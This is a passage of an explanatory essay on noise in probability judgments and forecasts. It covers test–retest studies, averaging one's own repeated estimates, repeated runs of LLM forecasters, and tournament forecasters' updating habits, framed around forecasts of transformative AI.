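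Much of the apparent disagreement between fingerprint examiners came from individual examiners being inconsistent. On pairs of prints from different fingers, examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70% as often as they disagreed with one another. Ulery and colleagues think much of this inconsistency comes from forcing a yes-or-no decision in borderline cases, where a slight change in how an examiner reads a print can change the answer. In clear cases, the same slight change doesn't affect the answer. But when a forecaster states a percentage, any change in how she reads the evidence can change the number.

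Experts are more consistent in some professions than in others. Ashton (2000) reviewed test–retest studies from medicine and psychology, meteorology, personnel management and business, and found that average reliability differed between fields. It also depended on whether the repeat tested a judge's internal consistency or stability over time. Ashton concluded that knowledge of the subject was "quite meager". Grimstad and Jørgensen cite research in which weather forecasters were far more consistent than stockbrokers. Learning the next day whether they were right may help weather forecasters, and people who forecast transformative AI don't get that feedback.

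*An Evaluation of the Reliability of Probability Judgments* (1993) reports the experiment closest to Ines's situation, because it asked people for probabilities. It compared three methods of asking and separated random variation from systematic changes such as the effects of practice. People gave reliable answers with every method, though their probabilities fell slightly during the experiment as they became less overconfident.

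This is only partly reassuring, because a reliability score can be high even when the answers move a lot. Suppose someone's settled views on three questions are 10%, 50% and 90%, and each answer has random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between the first and second sets of answers will be about 0.98, yet each answer will typically differ from its repeat by 7 points, as much as Ines's did.

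### Why one mind gives two answers

One explanation is that people estimate a probability by bringing examples to mind and counting. The psychologists Fintan Costello and Paul Watts built a theory of this kind, called "probability theory plus noise". Suppose 40% of all the futures Ines could imagine contain transformative AI by the end of 2030. She thinks of only ten, and if five of them contain it, she says 50%. On Friday she thinks of a different ten and may say 30%, although the futures she could imagine haven't changed.

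The size of this noise follows from ordinary sampling theory. The standard deviation of her answer is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the proportion in her store and N is the number of futures that she samples:

| Futures sampled | Standard deviation of one answer | Typical gap between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 points | 21.9 points |
| 25 | 9.8 points | 13.9 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 6.9 points |
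| 700 | 1.9 points | 2.6 points |

If a forecaster independently sampled about 100 futures each time she answered, her answers would typically differ by 7 points, the gap between Ines's Monday and Friday answers. She would need about 700 to reduce that to 2.6 points, the change that new evidence would typically justify over those four days. Nobody imagines 700 futures before answering, but real answers may still be steadier than the table implies, because people remember what they said last time and the same few vivid scenarios tend to come back.

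Fingerprint examiners also seem to sample the evidence. Ulery and colleagues cite an experiment in which the number of features an examiner found in the same print changed between the first viewing and the second.

Costello and Watts add a second source of error. Each time a person checks whether a remembered example counts, there is a small chance, d, of misreading it. If a proportion p of the remembered examples count, the person's average answer is (1 − 2d)p + d instead of p. With d at 10%, the average answer is 42% when p is 40%, which hardly matters, but it is about 11% when p is 1% and 86% when p is 95%. Random misreadings therefore produce a bias, because they pull the average answer towards 50%.

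This can be tested, because probability theory requires P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) to equal zero for any two events A and B. Misreading shifts each of the four answers by its own amount, but the shifts cancel in the sum, so people who get all four probabilities wrong should still average zero. Costello and Watts found that their participants' average was close to zero.

Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed a variant called the Bayesian sampler, in which people read their examples correctly but know that the sample is small, so they hedge by acting as if they had seen a few extra examples on each side. With one extra on each side, someone who thinks of ten futures and finds transformative AI in none of them says 1 in 12, or about 8%, instead of zero. Hedging pulls answers towards 50%, as misreading does, but it also makes them less variable. With ten futures and a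 true proportion of 40%, the standard deviation falls from 15.5 points to 12.9.

In both theories, a person's answers vary because each one draws on a new, small sample. Repeated answers are therefore partly independent, so averaging one's own estimates might help. Nobody remembers a real case of transformative AI, so forecasters have to sample from futures they imagine, and which futures come to mind probably depends on what they have read lately.

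### Noise in forecasts of real events

Test–retest studies are hard to run on forecasts of real events because the world changes between answers. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) instead compares forecasts with outcomes. Its BIN model splits the errors of a group of forecasters into bias, lack of information about the outcome, and noise, which is any variation in the forecasts unrelated to the outcome.

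Their example, like Augenblick and Rabin's, is a forecast of whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Someone who sees only the first toss forecasts 0% or 50%. These forecasts have a variance of 0.0625, all of which is information because it tracks the outcome. A second forecaster hears the results of two tosses without realising that only one belongs to the game, and says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The variance of these forecasts is 0.1875, but only 0.0625 of it tracks the outcome, and the other 0.125 is noise. Both forecasters have the same useful information and neither is biased, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.125 and the second 0.25. Someone who saw neither toss and always said 25% would score 0.1875, better than the second forecaster.

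Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The project assigned some volunteers at random to a short course in probability, and some to teams that could debate their forecasts. Each year it also picked out the top 2%, whom it called superforecasters, and put them in teams together. The model compared forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. The middle columns here show how much each part reduced the comparison group's Brier score:

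| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training, for people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Teams over individuals, untrained | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Teams over individuals, trained | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Superforecasters over trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |
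| Superforecasters over untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 50% |

The training course was meant to correct biases, such as ignoring how often similar events happen, but nearly all of its benefit came from reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it taught people to turn a vague hunch into a number more consistently. A trained forecaster is more likely to notice that 95% means odds of 19 to 1, while 90% means only 9 to 1. The superforecasters' figures need more careful interpretation because the project chose them for their accuracy, and a very noisy forecaster could hardly have qualified.

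By the model's estimate, removing all noise would cut an ordinary group's Brier score by about half, while either removing all bias or supplying all the missing information would cut it by about a quarter. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a later paper by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simply averaging people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

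The model's noise is much broader than occasion noise, so it doesn't follow that half of one forecaster's error would vanish if she answered on a better day. The model gives a whole group one figure for bias, so a forecaster who always forecasts higher than the others adds to the noise. So does someone who has believed for years that an irrelevant statistic predicts wars, even though she would give the same wrong forecast every day. The model also counts overconfidence as noise, and Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that its noise term could absorb errors that the model describes badly, although their checks with simulated data make this less likely. Occasion noise is part of the total, but the tournament data cannot show how much.

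The estimates suggest how far forecasters should trust their own reading of the evidence. The model assumes that people are unaware of the noise in their judgments, but its equations also show how much weight they should give their own reading if they knew about it. Untrained individuals, with an information score of 0.32 and a noise score of 1.02, should give it about a quarter of the weight they currently do (0.32 ÷ 1.34) and stay closer to the rate at which such events usually happen. Superforecasters, with scores of 0.60 and 0.28, should give it about two thirds of the weight they currently do.

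Economic forecasts also contain noise. In *Quantifying Noise in Survey Expectations*, Artūras Juodis and Simas Kučinskas modelled each professional forecaster's predictions as a personal leaning plus a response to news that reaches everyone, and treated the rest as noise. They estimated that noise makes up 10% to 30% of the forecasters' average squared error, about as much as bias. This measure is also broader than occasion noise, because it compares different people and nobody answers the same question twice.

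All of these forecasts concern fairly near events. The tournament questions in the BIN study stayed open for at most 180 days. For training in teams, the benefit of less noise was larger 30 to 60 days before the answer than in the last month. Noise plausibly matters even more when the answer is years away, but these data can't show it.

### Percentages or odds?

Sometimes the form of the answer matters more than anything the person knows. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presented a tournament report by the Forecasting Research Institute that included a survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave median chances of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X", after showing them ten example probabilities, mostly for rare events, such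 as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which were decreases by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

The institute changed two things at once, so the surveys can't show whether the odds or the examples had more effect. One reader of the announcement thought the low examples had anchored people. Another thought that people mostly see odds in settings such as lotteries, where the chances are tiny, and percentages in settings such as elections, where they aren't.

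The sampling theories suggest why such a question is easy to sway. Someone who thinks of ten futures will almost never find a 1-in-a-million event among them, and if they did, their estimate would be 10%. They have to get a number that small some other way, and the examples on the page are an easy source.

An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect on the tournament's experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could be a thousand times weaker and still make an enormous difference to estimates of AI risk. Ines's 40% can't change that much, since it can rise by a factor of 2.5 at most. But a forecaster who gives both a date for transformative AI and a small chance of catastrophe should expect the way someone asks to affect the chance far more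 than the date.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a study that asked the same people the same long-range AI question twice within a few days. Panels of experts answer the same questions repeatedly, but months apart, with AI news in between. Researchers have also polled audiences before and after a talk about AI risk, but the talk gave them new information.

The experiment would be cheap. Researchers could ask a panel how likely a stated milestone is by the end of 2030, hide the question among several dozen others, as Grimstad and Jørgensen did, and ask again a week later. The fingerprint study suggests that a week is long enough for most of the noise to appear. If news reached the whole panel during the week, the researchers could subtract the panel's average change from each expert's.

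By the daily yardstick, a rational credence of 50% on such a question typically moves by 3.4 points in a week. If the panelists' answers typically moved by 10 points in that time, new evidence would account for about 12% of the variance (3.4² ÷ 10²), and noise would be the most likely explanation for the rest.

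## Does averaging your own repeated estimates help?

Suppose Ines learned nothing between saying 40% on Monday and 47% on Friday. She could keep either number, or average them and say 43.5%. Psychologists call several estimates of one quantity by the same person an inner crowd, by analogy with crowds whose average guess is more accurate than most of their members' guesses. Averaging an inner crowd reduces occasion noise, but it can't reduce an error that the person makes every time.

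### The arithmetic

Say that Ines's settled view is 10 points too high, and that occasion noise shifts each of her answers with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that two answers typically differ by 7. The average of n answers then has an expected squared error of 10² + 5²/n:

| What she averages | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One answer | 125 |
| Two of her own answers | 112.5 |
| Ten of her own answers | 102.5 |
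| Unlimited answers of her own | 100 |
| One answer of hers and one from an equally good, independent person | 62.5 |

The other person helps so much because their settled error is unrelated to Ines's and will often point the other way. The average of one answer from each of T such people has an expected squared error of 125/T, which falls to 100 when T is 1.25. Averaging Ines's own answers can only bring the error down towards 100, however many she gives, so it can never do better than averaging 1.25 people.

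The formula assumes that the noise in each estimate is independent. If Ines remembers Monday's answer, some of Monday's noise will carry over to Friday. With a correlation of 0.6 between the noise in the two answers, their average has an expected squared error of 120 instead of 112.5. If she repeats Monday's answer on Friday, the expected squared error stays at 125.

A more general rule covers both settled errors and leftover noise. If estimates are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, then n of them are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With fresh noise, 100 of Ines's 125 comes from an error that all her answers share, so r is 0.8. Two answers are then worth 1.11 independent ones, and an unlimited number are worth 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 again.

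Averaging improves steadiness more than accuracy. If Ines reports the average of four answers each time, two of her reports will typically differ by 3.5 points instead of 7, but both will still be about 10 points too high.

### Asking the same person twice

Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked, without warning, for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first guess in both groups, and the gain was about twice as large after three weeks.

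Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with a plan that they registered in advance. They also gathered results from two other attempts at the immediate version, one by Hourihan and Benjamin (2010) and an unpublished one by Banker and McCoy. Here are the mean squared errors, in squared percentage points:

| Experiment | People | Delay | First guess | Second guess | Average of both | Gain over first guess |
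|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | 255 | None | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8% |
| Hourihan and Benjamin | 170 | None | 502 | 565 | 484 | 4% |
| Banker and McCoy | 201 | None | 463 | 509 | 452 | 2% |
| Steegen and colleagues | 471 | None | 589 | 615 | 541 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler | 173 | Three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 18% |
| Steegen and colleagues | 140 | Three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 10% |

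Averaging your own estimates gives a real but small gain. In Vul and Pashler's study, it reduced the typical error from about 23.6 points to 22.5 for people who guessed again immediately. Steegen and colleagues did not confirm that waiting adds a further benefit. In their study, averaging reduced squared error relative to the first guess by 50 squared points when people waited three weeks to guess again, and by 48 when they guessed again immediately. Waiting did help when they compared the average with the second guess, but they had not planned that comparison.

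In every row, the second guess was worse than the first. Replacing the first guess with the second, as a forecaster does when discarding Monday's number for Friday's, would have reduced accuracy in these experiments, while averaging the two would have improved it. The second guesses may have been worse partly because Vul and Pashler, and Steegen and colleagues, required a different answer, which forced people to abandon a first guess they still thought best.

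*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) reports a much larger test, using 1.2 million entries in a Dutch casino chain's guessing contest. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, Holland Casino invited visitors to guess how many objects were in a container shaped like a champagne glass, and shared €100,000 among the closest guessers. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once. Averaging a person's first two guesses reduced the squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, by 21% in 2013, 19% in 2014 and 14% in 2015, compared with the first guess alone.

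The researchers estimated that averaging unlimited guesses from one person was as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.6 to 2.1 people. Some of that benefit came from learning, since people's later guesses were better. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's guesses to remove this effect, the figure fell to about 1.5, which means that the variance of people's persistent errors was about twice that of the random noise in their guesses.

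Repeated estimates from one person probably help less for AI timelines than they did in the casino. The casino's visitors were all looking at the same container, whereas AI forecasters also differ in what they have read and which arguments they accept. If forecasters' settled median dates for a milestone had a standard deviation of 8 years, and each person's date varied from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 2 years, averaging unlimited estimates from one person would be as accurate as averaging single estimates from 1 + 4/64, or 1.06, people.

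Waiting seemed to help the casino's guessers. Two guesses a person entered at the same time had a correlation above 0.8, and averaging them cut the squared error by 16% to 18%. When the guesses were more than five weeks apart, the correlation was about 0.5 and averaging cut the squared error by about 30%. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that the part of a person's error that fades with time halves about every eight days. But people chose when to guess again and could talk to others in between, so the delay may not explain all of the improvement. Even with unlimited waiting, one person's guesses were worth slightly less than two people's.

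### Trying to disagree with yourself

Instead of waiting, a person can look for reasons their first estimate might be wrong. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to estimate the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half the students then estimated the dates again. The others were shown each first answer, assumed it was wrong, thought of reasons why, considered whether it was too high or too low, and gave a new date. Averaging the two dates reduced error by 0.3% for the students who only repeated the task and by 4.1% for those who looked for reasons they were wrong. Averaging with another student's answer would have reduced it by 7.1%.

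Herzog and Hertwig attribute the differences to how often two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the right answer is 100 and the guesses are 110 and 120, their average is off by 15, which is no better on average than picking one of the two at random. If the guesses are 110 and 80, their average is off by only 5. Students' two dates fell on opposite sides 7.9% of the time when they repeated the task and 13.6% of the time when they argued with themselves, compared with 17.6% for dates from two different students.

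White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, disputed the value of the special instructions. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median gain over the 40 events, which is zero for anyone who repeats more than half of their answers, regardless of the rest. The advantage of the instructions disappeared with measures that do not depend on how many answers people repeat. In reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) listed eight studies, including White and Antonakis's own, in which averaging one person's estimates improved accuracy. Both sides accept that the inner crowd works, but they disagree about whether people need instructions to use it.

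Asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low, one of the instructions, may even do harm. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports nine studies in which 8,465 people estimated such things as the share of survey respondents who prefer politics to sports, the margins of basketball games and stock prices. Some participants, chosen at random, were asked this question before their second guess, which made them more likely to give a second guess more extreme than the first. For most questions this reduced the benefit of averaging, and sometimes it eliminated the benefit or made averaging harmful. Asking helped only when the true answer was extreme.

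Suppose someone's guesses average 55, which is correct, with noise of 10 points, and her first guess is 62. If she starts afresh, her next guess will probably be lower, and Gaertig and Simmons calculate a 64% chance that the average of the two will be more accurate than 62. If she instead treats 62 as her best answer and adjusts it up or down at random, the chance falls to 44%. Ines would be doing the first if she worked out her forecast again from scratch, and the second if she asked herself whether 47% looks too high.

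Averaging your own estimates doesn't help with every kind of question. Müller-Trede (2011), in *Repeated judgment sampling*, found that it improved estimates of historical dates and percentages, by a quarter to a third as much as averaging with a second person's estimate. It didn't improve estimates of general quantities, such as the distance from Barcelona to Hamburg. Telling people the range in which the answer lay did not change this.

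Müller-Trede also showed participants their own two answers and paid them for the accuracy of a third. Only a small minority consistently averaged the two. More than 30% of the third answers fell outside the range of the first two, and overall they were no more accurate than the first answers. Looking back at old estimates before making a new one is therefore a poor substitute for calculating the average.

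### Does it work for probabilities?

Most of these experiments asked about facts that the researchers could look up, but nobody can look up the correct probability of transformative AI by 2030. Ariely and colleagues (2000) tested averaging on probability judgments, and Gaertig and Simmons list their experiment among those that found a small benefit from the inner crowd.

In a newer study, *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) showed 113 people the same 80 pairs of faces three times in one session. For each pair, participants rated their confidence on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". They were right 81.8% of the time in the first round. Averaging each person's three ratings raised this to 84.0%, and averaging three different people's ratings raised it to 88.5%. The correlation between one person's ratings in two rounds was about 0.7,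 while the correlation between two people's ratings was 0.54. A second group of 83 people did the three rounds a week apart and gained about as much, so this experiment, like that of Steegen and colleagues, gives little support to waiting between rounds.

Under the Brier score, averaging is also mathematically guaranteed to do at least as well as the separate forecasts do on average. If Ines says 30% on one day and 50% on another and the event happens, her forecasts score 0.49 and 0.25, an average of 0.37. Their mean, 40%, scores 0.36. If the event doesn't happen, her forecasts average 0.17 and their mean scores 0.16. The gain is 0.01 either way, which is the variance of her two forecasts. The mean may still score worse than the better of the two, but she can't know in advance which one that is.

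When the noise is 5 percentage points, the guaranteed gain from averaging is tiny. The noise adds 0.0025 to a single estimate's expected squared error, and averaging two estimates removes half of that.

### Mean, median or log-odds?

The guarantee belongs to the ordinary mean. Forecasters also use the median, or they average log-odds. To do that, they convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), average the logarithms of the odds, and convert the result back into a probability. When the estimates are close together and not near 0% or 100%, the choice hardly matters. The five answers that Ines gave earlier, 33, 47, 38, 44 and 38, have a mean of 40, a median of 38 and a log-odds average of 39.9. The rules diverge when the estimates are spread out or one is extreme:

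| Estimates | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10%, 40% | 18.3% | 10% | 13.6% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 1.9% |

A single wild answer has little effect on the median, so the median protects well against slips such as typing 90 for 9. Changing one answer from 5% to 0.01% barely moves the mean but moves the log-odds average far more. That makes sense if the forecaster had strong evidence for 0.01%, but it is dangerous if the number was a moment's impression. A single answer of 0% would bring the log-odds average down to 0%.

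*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains why the guarantee doesn't extend to averaging log-odds. Suppose the estimates are 1% and 50% and the event happens. The two forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.615, where lower is better. Averaging the probabilities gives 25.5%, which scores 0.555, but averaging the log-odds gives 9.1%, which scores 0.826. The paper still used log-odds averaging on one forecasting benchmark because it worked better there, though it was not consistently better.

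Averaging dates raises a similar problem because estimates can be too high by much more than they can be too low. The casino guesses could be far too high but never below zero, and their ordinary mean was between 346% and 911% above the true number. The geometric mean, which averages logarithms, ranged from 32% below the true number to 86% above it. If a forecaster estimates at different times that a milestone is 3, 5 and 30 years away, the ordinary mean is 12.7 years, the geometric mean is 7.7 and the median is 5. A forecaster who has written down a credence for every year can avoid choosing between these methods by averaging the credences for each year and taking the median date from the combined curve.

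### Running an AI forecaster ten times

Researchers can test averaging repeated estimates more cleanly on an AI system than on a person, because they can run the system again with no memory of its last answer. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that single runs of a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater were unstable. One run might miss an important news story, and another might start from the wrong estimate of how often similar events happen.

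The plain mean of several runs was hard to beat. When Alur and colleagues asked a language model to read all the forecasts and weigh them, its answer was much less accurate than the mean because it gave too much weight to outliers. They did improve on the mean by having a model find where the runs disagreed and search for facts to settle those points.

The gains from averaging alone are modest. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ten times on 1,587 questions. Averaging the runs lowered its Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142, a 6.6% improvement. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), taking the median of five runs improved one model's score by about 3%.

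Yuan and colleagues did better by asking different questions instead of repeating the same one. They had the system forecast the opposite event, the rival outcomes, and stricter and looser versions of each question, then trained a small model to reconcile the answers. This improved the score by 9.3%, but only by 2.7% when the small model was not given the reasoning behind the forecasts. A person could similarly make separate estimates of the chances that transformative AI will and will not arrive by 2030, then check that they add up to 100%.

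Averaging more runs can't remove an error that every run shares. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked several models whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Repeated runs typically moved a forecast by about 2 points, but every model's average forecast was too low, at 66% to 71%, when 75% of the trials were completed. DeepSeek was far noisier than the other models, and jumped between 0% and 100% on about a fifth of a 150-trial sample. Alur and colleagues found another shared error, a tendency to hedge towards 50%, which they corrected by moving the final forecast further from 50%.

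*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) had four models predict how venture projects would rank, ten times each, and found mixed and modest gains from combining the runs. It notes that if the errors of repeated runs have a correlation of 0.9, ten runs are worth about 1.1 independent ones, and concludes that money is probably better spent on a more capable model.

### Three methods, one forecaster

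Forecasters who reach a date by several methods and compare the results are also using an inner crowd. The AI Futures Project did this in August 2026 for its Automated Coder milestone. The group extrapolated three trends, each up to the level its members expected when the milestone arrives:

- **Time horizon:** the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, in terms of how long they take people.
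- **Coding uplift:** how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at leading AI companies.
- **Revenue:** the annual revenue of the leading AI developer, which the group linked to how capable its models are.

The uplift method is simple enough to do by hand. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, guessed that AI currently makes engineers twice as fast, that it would make them 20 times as fast at the milestone, and that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

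Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for all three methods, and the group's model turned them into dates that nearly coincided. He was struck that the methods had agreed "independently", which made him slightly more confident in the forecast.

The methods are less independent than that suggests. They share one model, with the same assumptions about the growth of computing power and how much AI speeds up its own development, and differ only in how they set the level of ability that the milestone requires. They also draw on the same few companies, so a burst of progress at one of them would steepen all three trends. And one person, Kokotajlo, guessed the inputs. A METR study estimated the current speed-up at 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold, which METR thought too low, while a survey of Anthropic's staff put it at 4-fold. With Kokotajlo's other two guesses unchanged, a current speed-up of 1.2 puts the milestone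 33 months away and one of 4 puts it 13 months away. Someone who already expects the milestone in about two years could easily choose a speed-up in between.

The group acknowledged this risk, writing that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing their inputs. They tried not to look at the resulting dates first, but Eli Lifland saw the output of a simpler uplift model before settling on inputs for that method. The members' guesses were also not fully independent, because Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland on the doubling time.

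Agreement between methods shows that the noise is small, but the methods could still share an error. Suppose each method's date has an error with a standard deviation of 12 months. If the errors were independent, averaging three methods would reduce the standard deviation to 6.9 months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, about what Carragher and Hancock found between one person's repeated ratings, it would fall only to 10.7 months, the same as averaging 1.25 independent methods.

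Combining the methods didn't itself make the forecast more certain. The group used a weighted mixture, which averages the probabilities for each date, and a mixture's variance can't be smaller than the average variance of its parts. Kokotajlo added the extra confidence as a further judgment, and the other two forecasters adjusted in the opposite direction. Lifland moved the dates later to allow for undiscovered flaws in the model. Brendan Halstead thought the model's probabilities of an Automated Coder, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, were too confident and cut them to 60% and 80%.

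## Do tournament forecasters change their minds too much or too little?

Augenblick and Rabin found 20% too much movement in forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's tournament. Yet most of the tournament's regular updaters would have ended with slightly better forecasts if they had made every change a little bigger. Both results can be right because the first concerns the whole path of a forecast and the second concerns only the final forecast.

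### The tournament

The Good Judgment Project won a contest among several research groups to forecast world events, sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US agency. Each group ran its own tournament on the same questions, which looked from a few weeks to several months ahead, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). The project recruited volunteers through mailing lists, blogs and news coverage, and took only people who had finished a bachelor's degree or nearly had.

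Volunteers could change a forecast at any time before the question closed. The project scored each volunteer's current forecast every day and averaged the scores, so anyone who learned something useful had a reason to update at once. People who forecast on at least 25 questions received gift certificates worth $150 or $250 a season. Nobody earned money for accuracy, though there was a leaderboard.

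Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 volunteers who worked alone and had changed their forecast on at least ten questions. Half of the 481 questions were open for 81 days or less. They measured three habits, illustrated with a forecast of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose power in Syria by a certain date. A forecaster enters 25%, then 25% again, then 45%, and finally 9%. Their frequency is three, counting the first forecast and the two changes. Their average change is 28 points, because the two changes were 20 and 36 points. Their confirmation rate is 25%, because one of the four entries repeated the old number.

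The average volunteer made 2.0 forecasts per question, a first number and one change, and the average change was 20 points. About 19% of entries were confirmations. The 175 superforecasters, once they were working in their elite teams, made 5.1 forecasts per question, and their average change was 11 points. Total movement, the sum of the squared changes, was roughly the same for both groups, at 0.04 for one change of 20 points and about 0.05 for 4.1 changes of 11 points.

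### Who scored best

To keep luck out of the comparison, Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times. The habits were very stable. How often a person updated on one half had a correlation of 0.98 with how often they updated on the other. The correlation was 0.79 for the size of their changes and 0.75 for their accuracy.

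They then divided people at the median frequency, 1.6 forecasts per question, and the median size, 19 points. The project's version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so a permanent 50% on a yes-or-no question earns 0.5 instead of 0.25. Discrimination is how well a person's forecasts separate the things that happen from the things that don't, and higher is better:

| Updating habit | People | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
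|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

Forecasters who made small, frequent changes scored about a third better than those who made large, rare ones. Confirming a forecast by re-entering the old number mattered less. Forecasters who almost never did this had a predicted score of 0.35, against 0.37 for those who did it 37% of the time (lower is better), and among superforecasters the difference could have been chance. This is weak evidence against checking a forecast and leaving it alone.

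Forecasters who updated often logged in more, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics to begin with, so their greater accuracy probably came from taking in more information. Those who made small updates did these things no more than others and knew no more about politics, but they did better on tests of reasoning. Updating more often also seems to have diminishing returns. Among superforecasters, who already updated often, the link between frequency and accuracy was a third weaker and no longer statistically significant.

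### Would smaller changes have helped?

Atanasov and colleagues warn against taking this as advice to shrink every update. Small updaters were more accurate mostly because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. Frequent updaters started out no better than anyone else but had clearly better forecasts by the end.

The study also tested the advice by keeping each volunteer's first forecast and making every later change up to 30% smaller or 30% larger. With changes 30% smaller, the Assad forecaster goes from 25% to 39% to about 14%, and with changes 30% larger, from 25% to 51% to about 4%. The study then scored the last forecast. Shrinking the changes made Brier scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% made scores only 0.3% better. About 65% of people would have scored better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones, and the median forecaster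 did best with changes 10% larger. Even the small updaters would have scored 0.7% better with larger changes.

The results of the project's hour-long training course fit the same explanation. The course didn't advise volunteers to make small changes, but those who took it changed their forecasts by an average of 19 points at a time, compared with 22 for untrained volunteers. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller changes account for 29% of the course's effect on accuracy, but the changes may have been smaller because the course improved first forecasts, leaving less to correct.

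### Twenty per cent too much movement

Augenblick and Rabin used the same project's data to test for excess movement. The September 2019 version of their paper, published in final form in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2021, covers 3,408 volunteers and 291 events from the first three seasons. They added a last entry of 0% or 100% to each series of forecasts once the outcome was known. Movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty, and 64% of the volunteers showed excess movement.

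Much of that excess didn't come from people going back and forth. Augenblick and Rabin also give the result without the final entry, and the average volunteer made 119 forecasts on 55 events, which is enough to work out where the excess arose. Per question, it comes to roughly this:

| Stage | Movement | Uncertainty removed | Too much movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the forecaster chose to make | 0.048 | 0.036 | 32% |
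| Final jump to the truth | 0.130 | 0.112 | 16% |
| Whole question | 0.177 | 0.148 | 20% |

The second row shows overconfidence. If people's last forecasts had been calibrated, their average squared error would have been 0.112, but it was 0.130. This gap accounts for about three fifths of the total excess. The first row is the better guide for transformative AI, because the final jump hasn't happened. When these volunteers changed a forecast, they moved it about a third more than the fall in their uncertainty could justify.

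People who move their forecasts too much also tend to keep doing so. A person's excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.23 with their excess in the second half, and this rose to 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average. Atanasov and colleagues ran the same test on their 515 volunteers and found an average excess of 0.074 per question among people who made large changes. Among those who made small changes, it was 0.006, close to the zero expected of a rational forecaster.

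### Could it all be noise?

Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much random error in stated forecasts would explain all of the excess movement. The error would need a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points on average, and about 13 points for forecasts near 50%, which they judged implausibly high.

That judgment looks too quick. By the sampling formula, a person who estimates a 50% chance by thinking of 15 examples has noise of 13 points (√(0.25/15)), and few volunteers can have thought of many more before answering. When Grimstad and Jørgensen's professional software consultants estimated the same job twice, their estimates typically differed by half. The volunteers also rounded heavily. Apart from confirmations, their most common changes were 10 points and 5 points. In the BIN model, which defines noise more broadly, noise accounted for about half of an ordinary group's Brier score.

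There is good reason to doubt that noise explains all of the excess movement, however. The calculation assumes that the noise in each answer is independent, but someone who remembers saying 60% last month will repeat part of that answer's error. Noise of 5 points, as in Ines's case, would account for a little over a third of the excess. The true share is unknown, because nobody asked these volunteers the same question twice with no news in between. Whatever the cause, the extra movement wasn't a response to evidence, and a forecaster would be better off without it.

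### How both findings can hold

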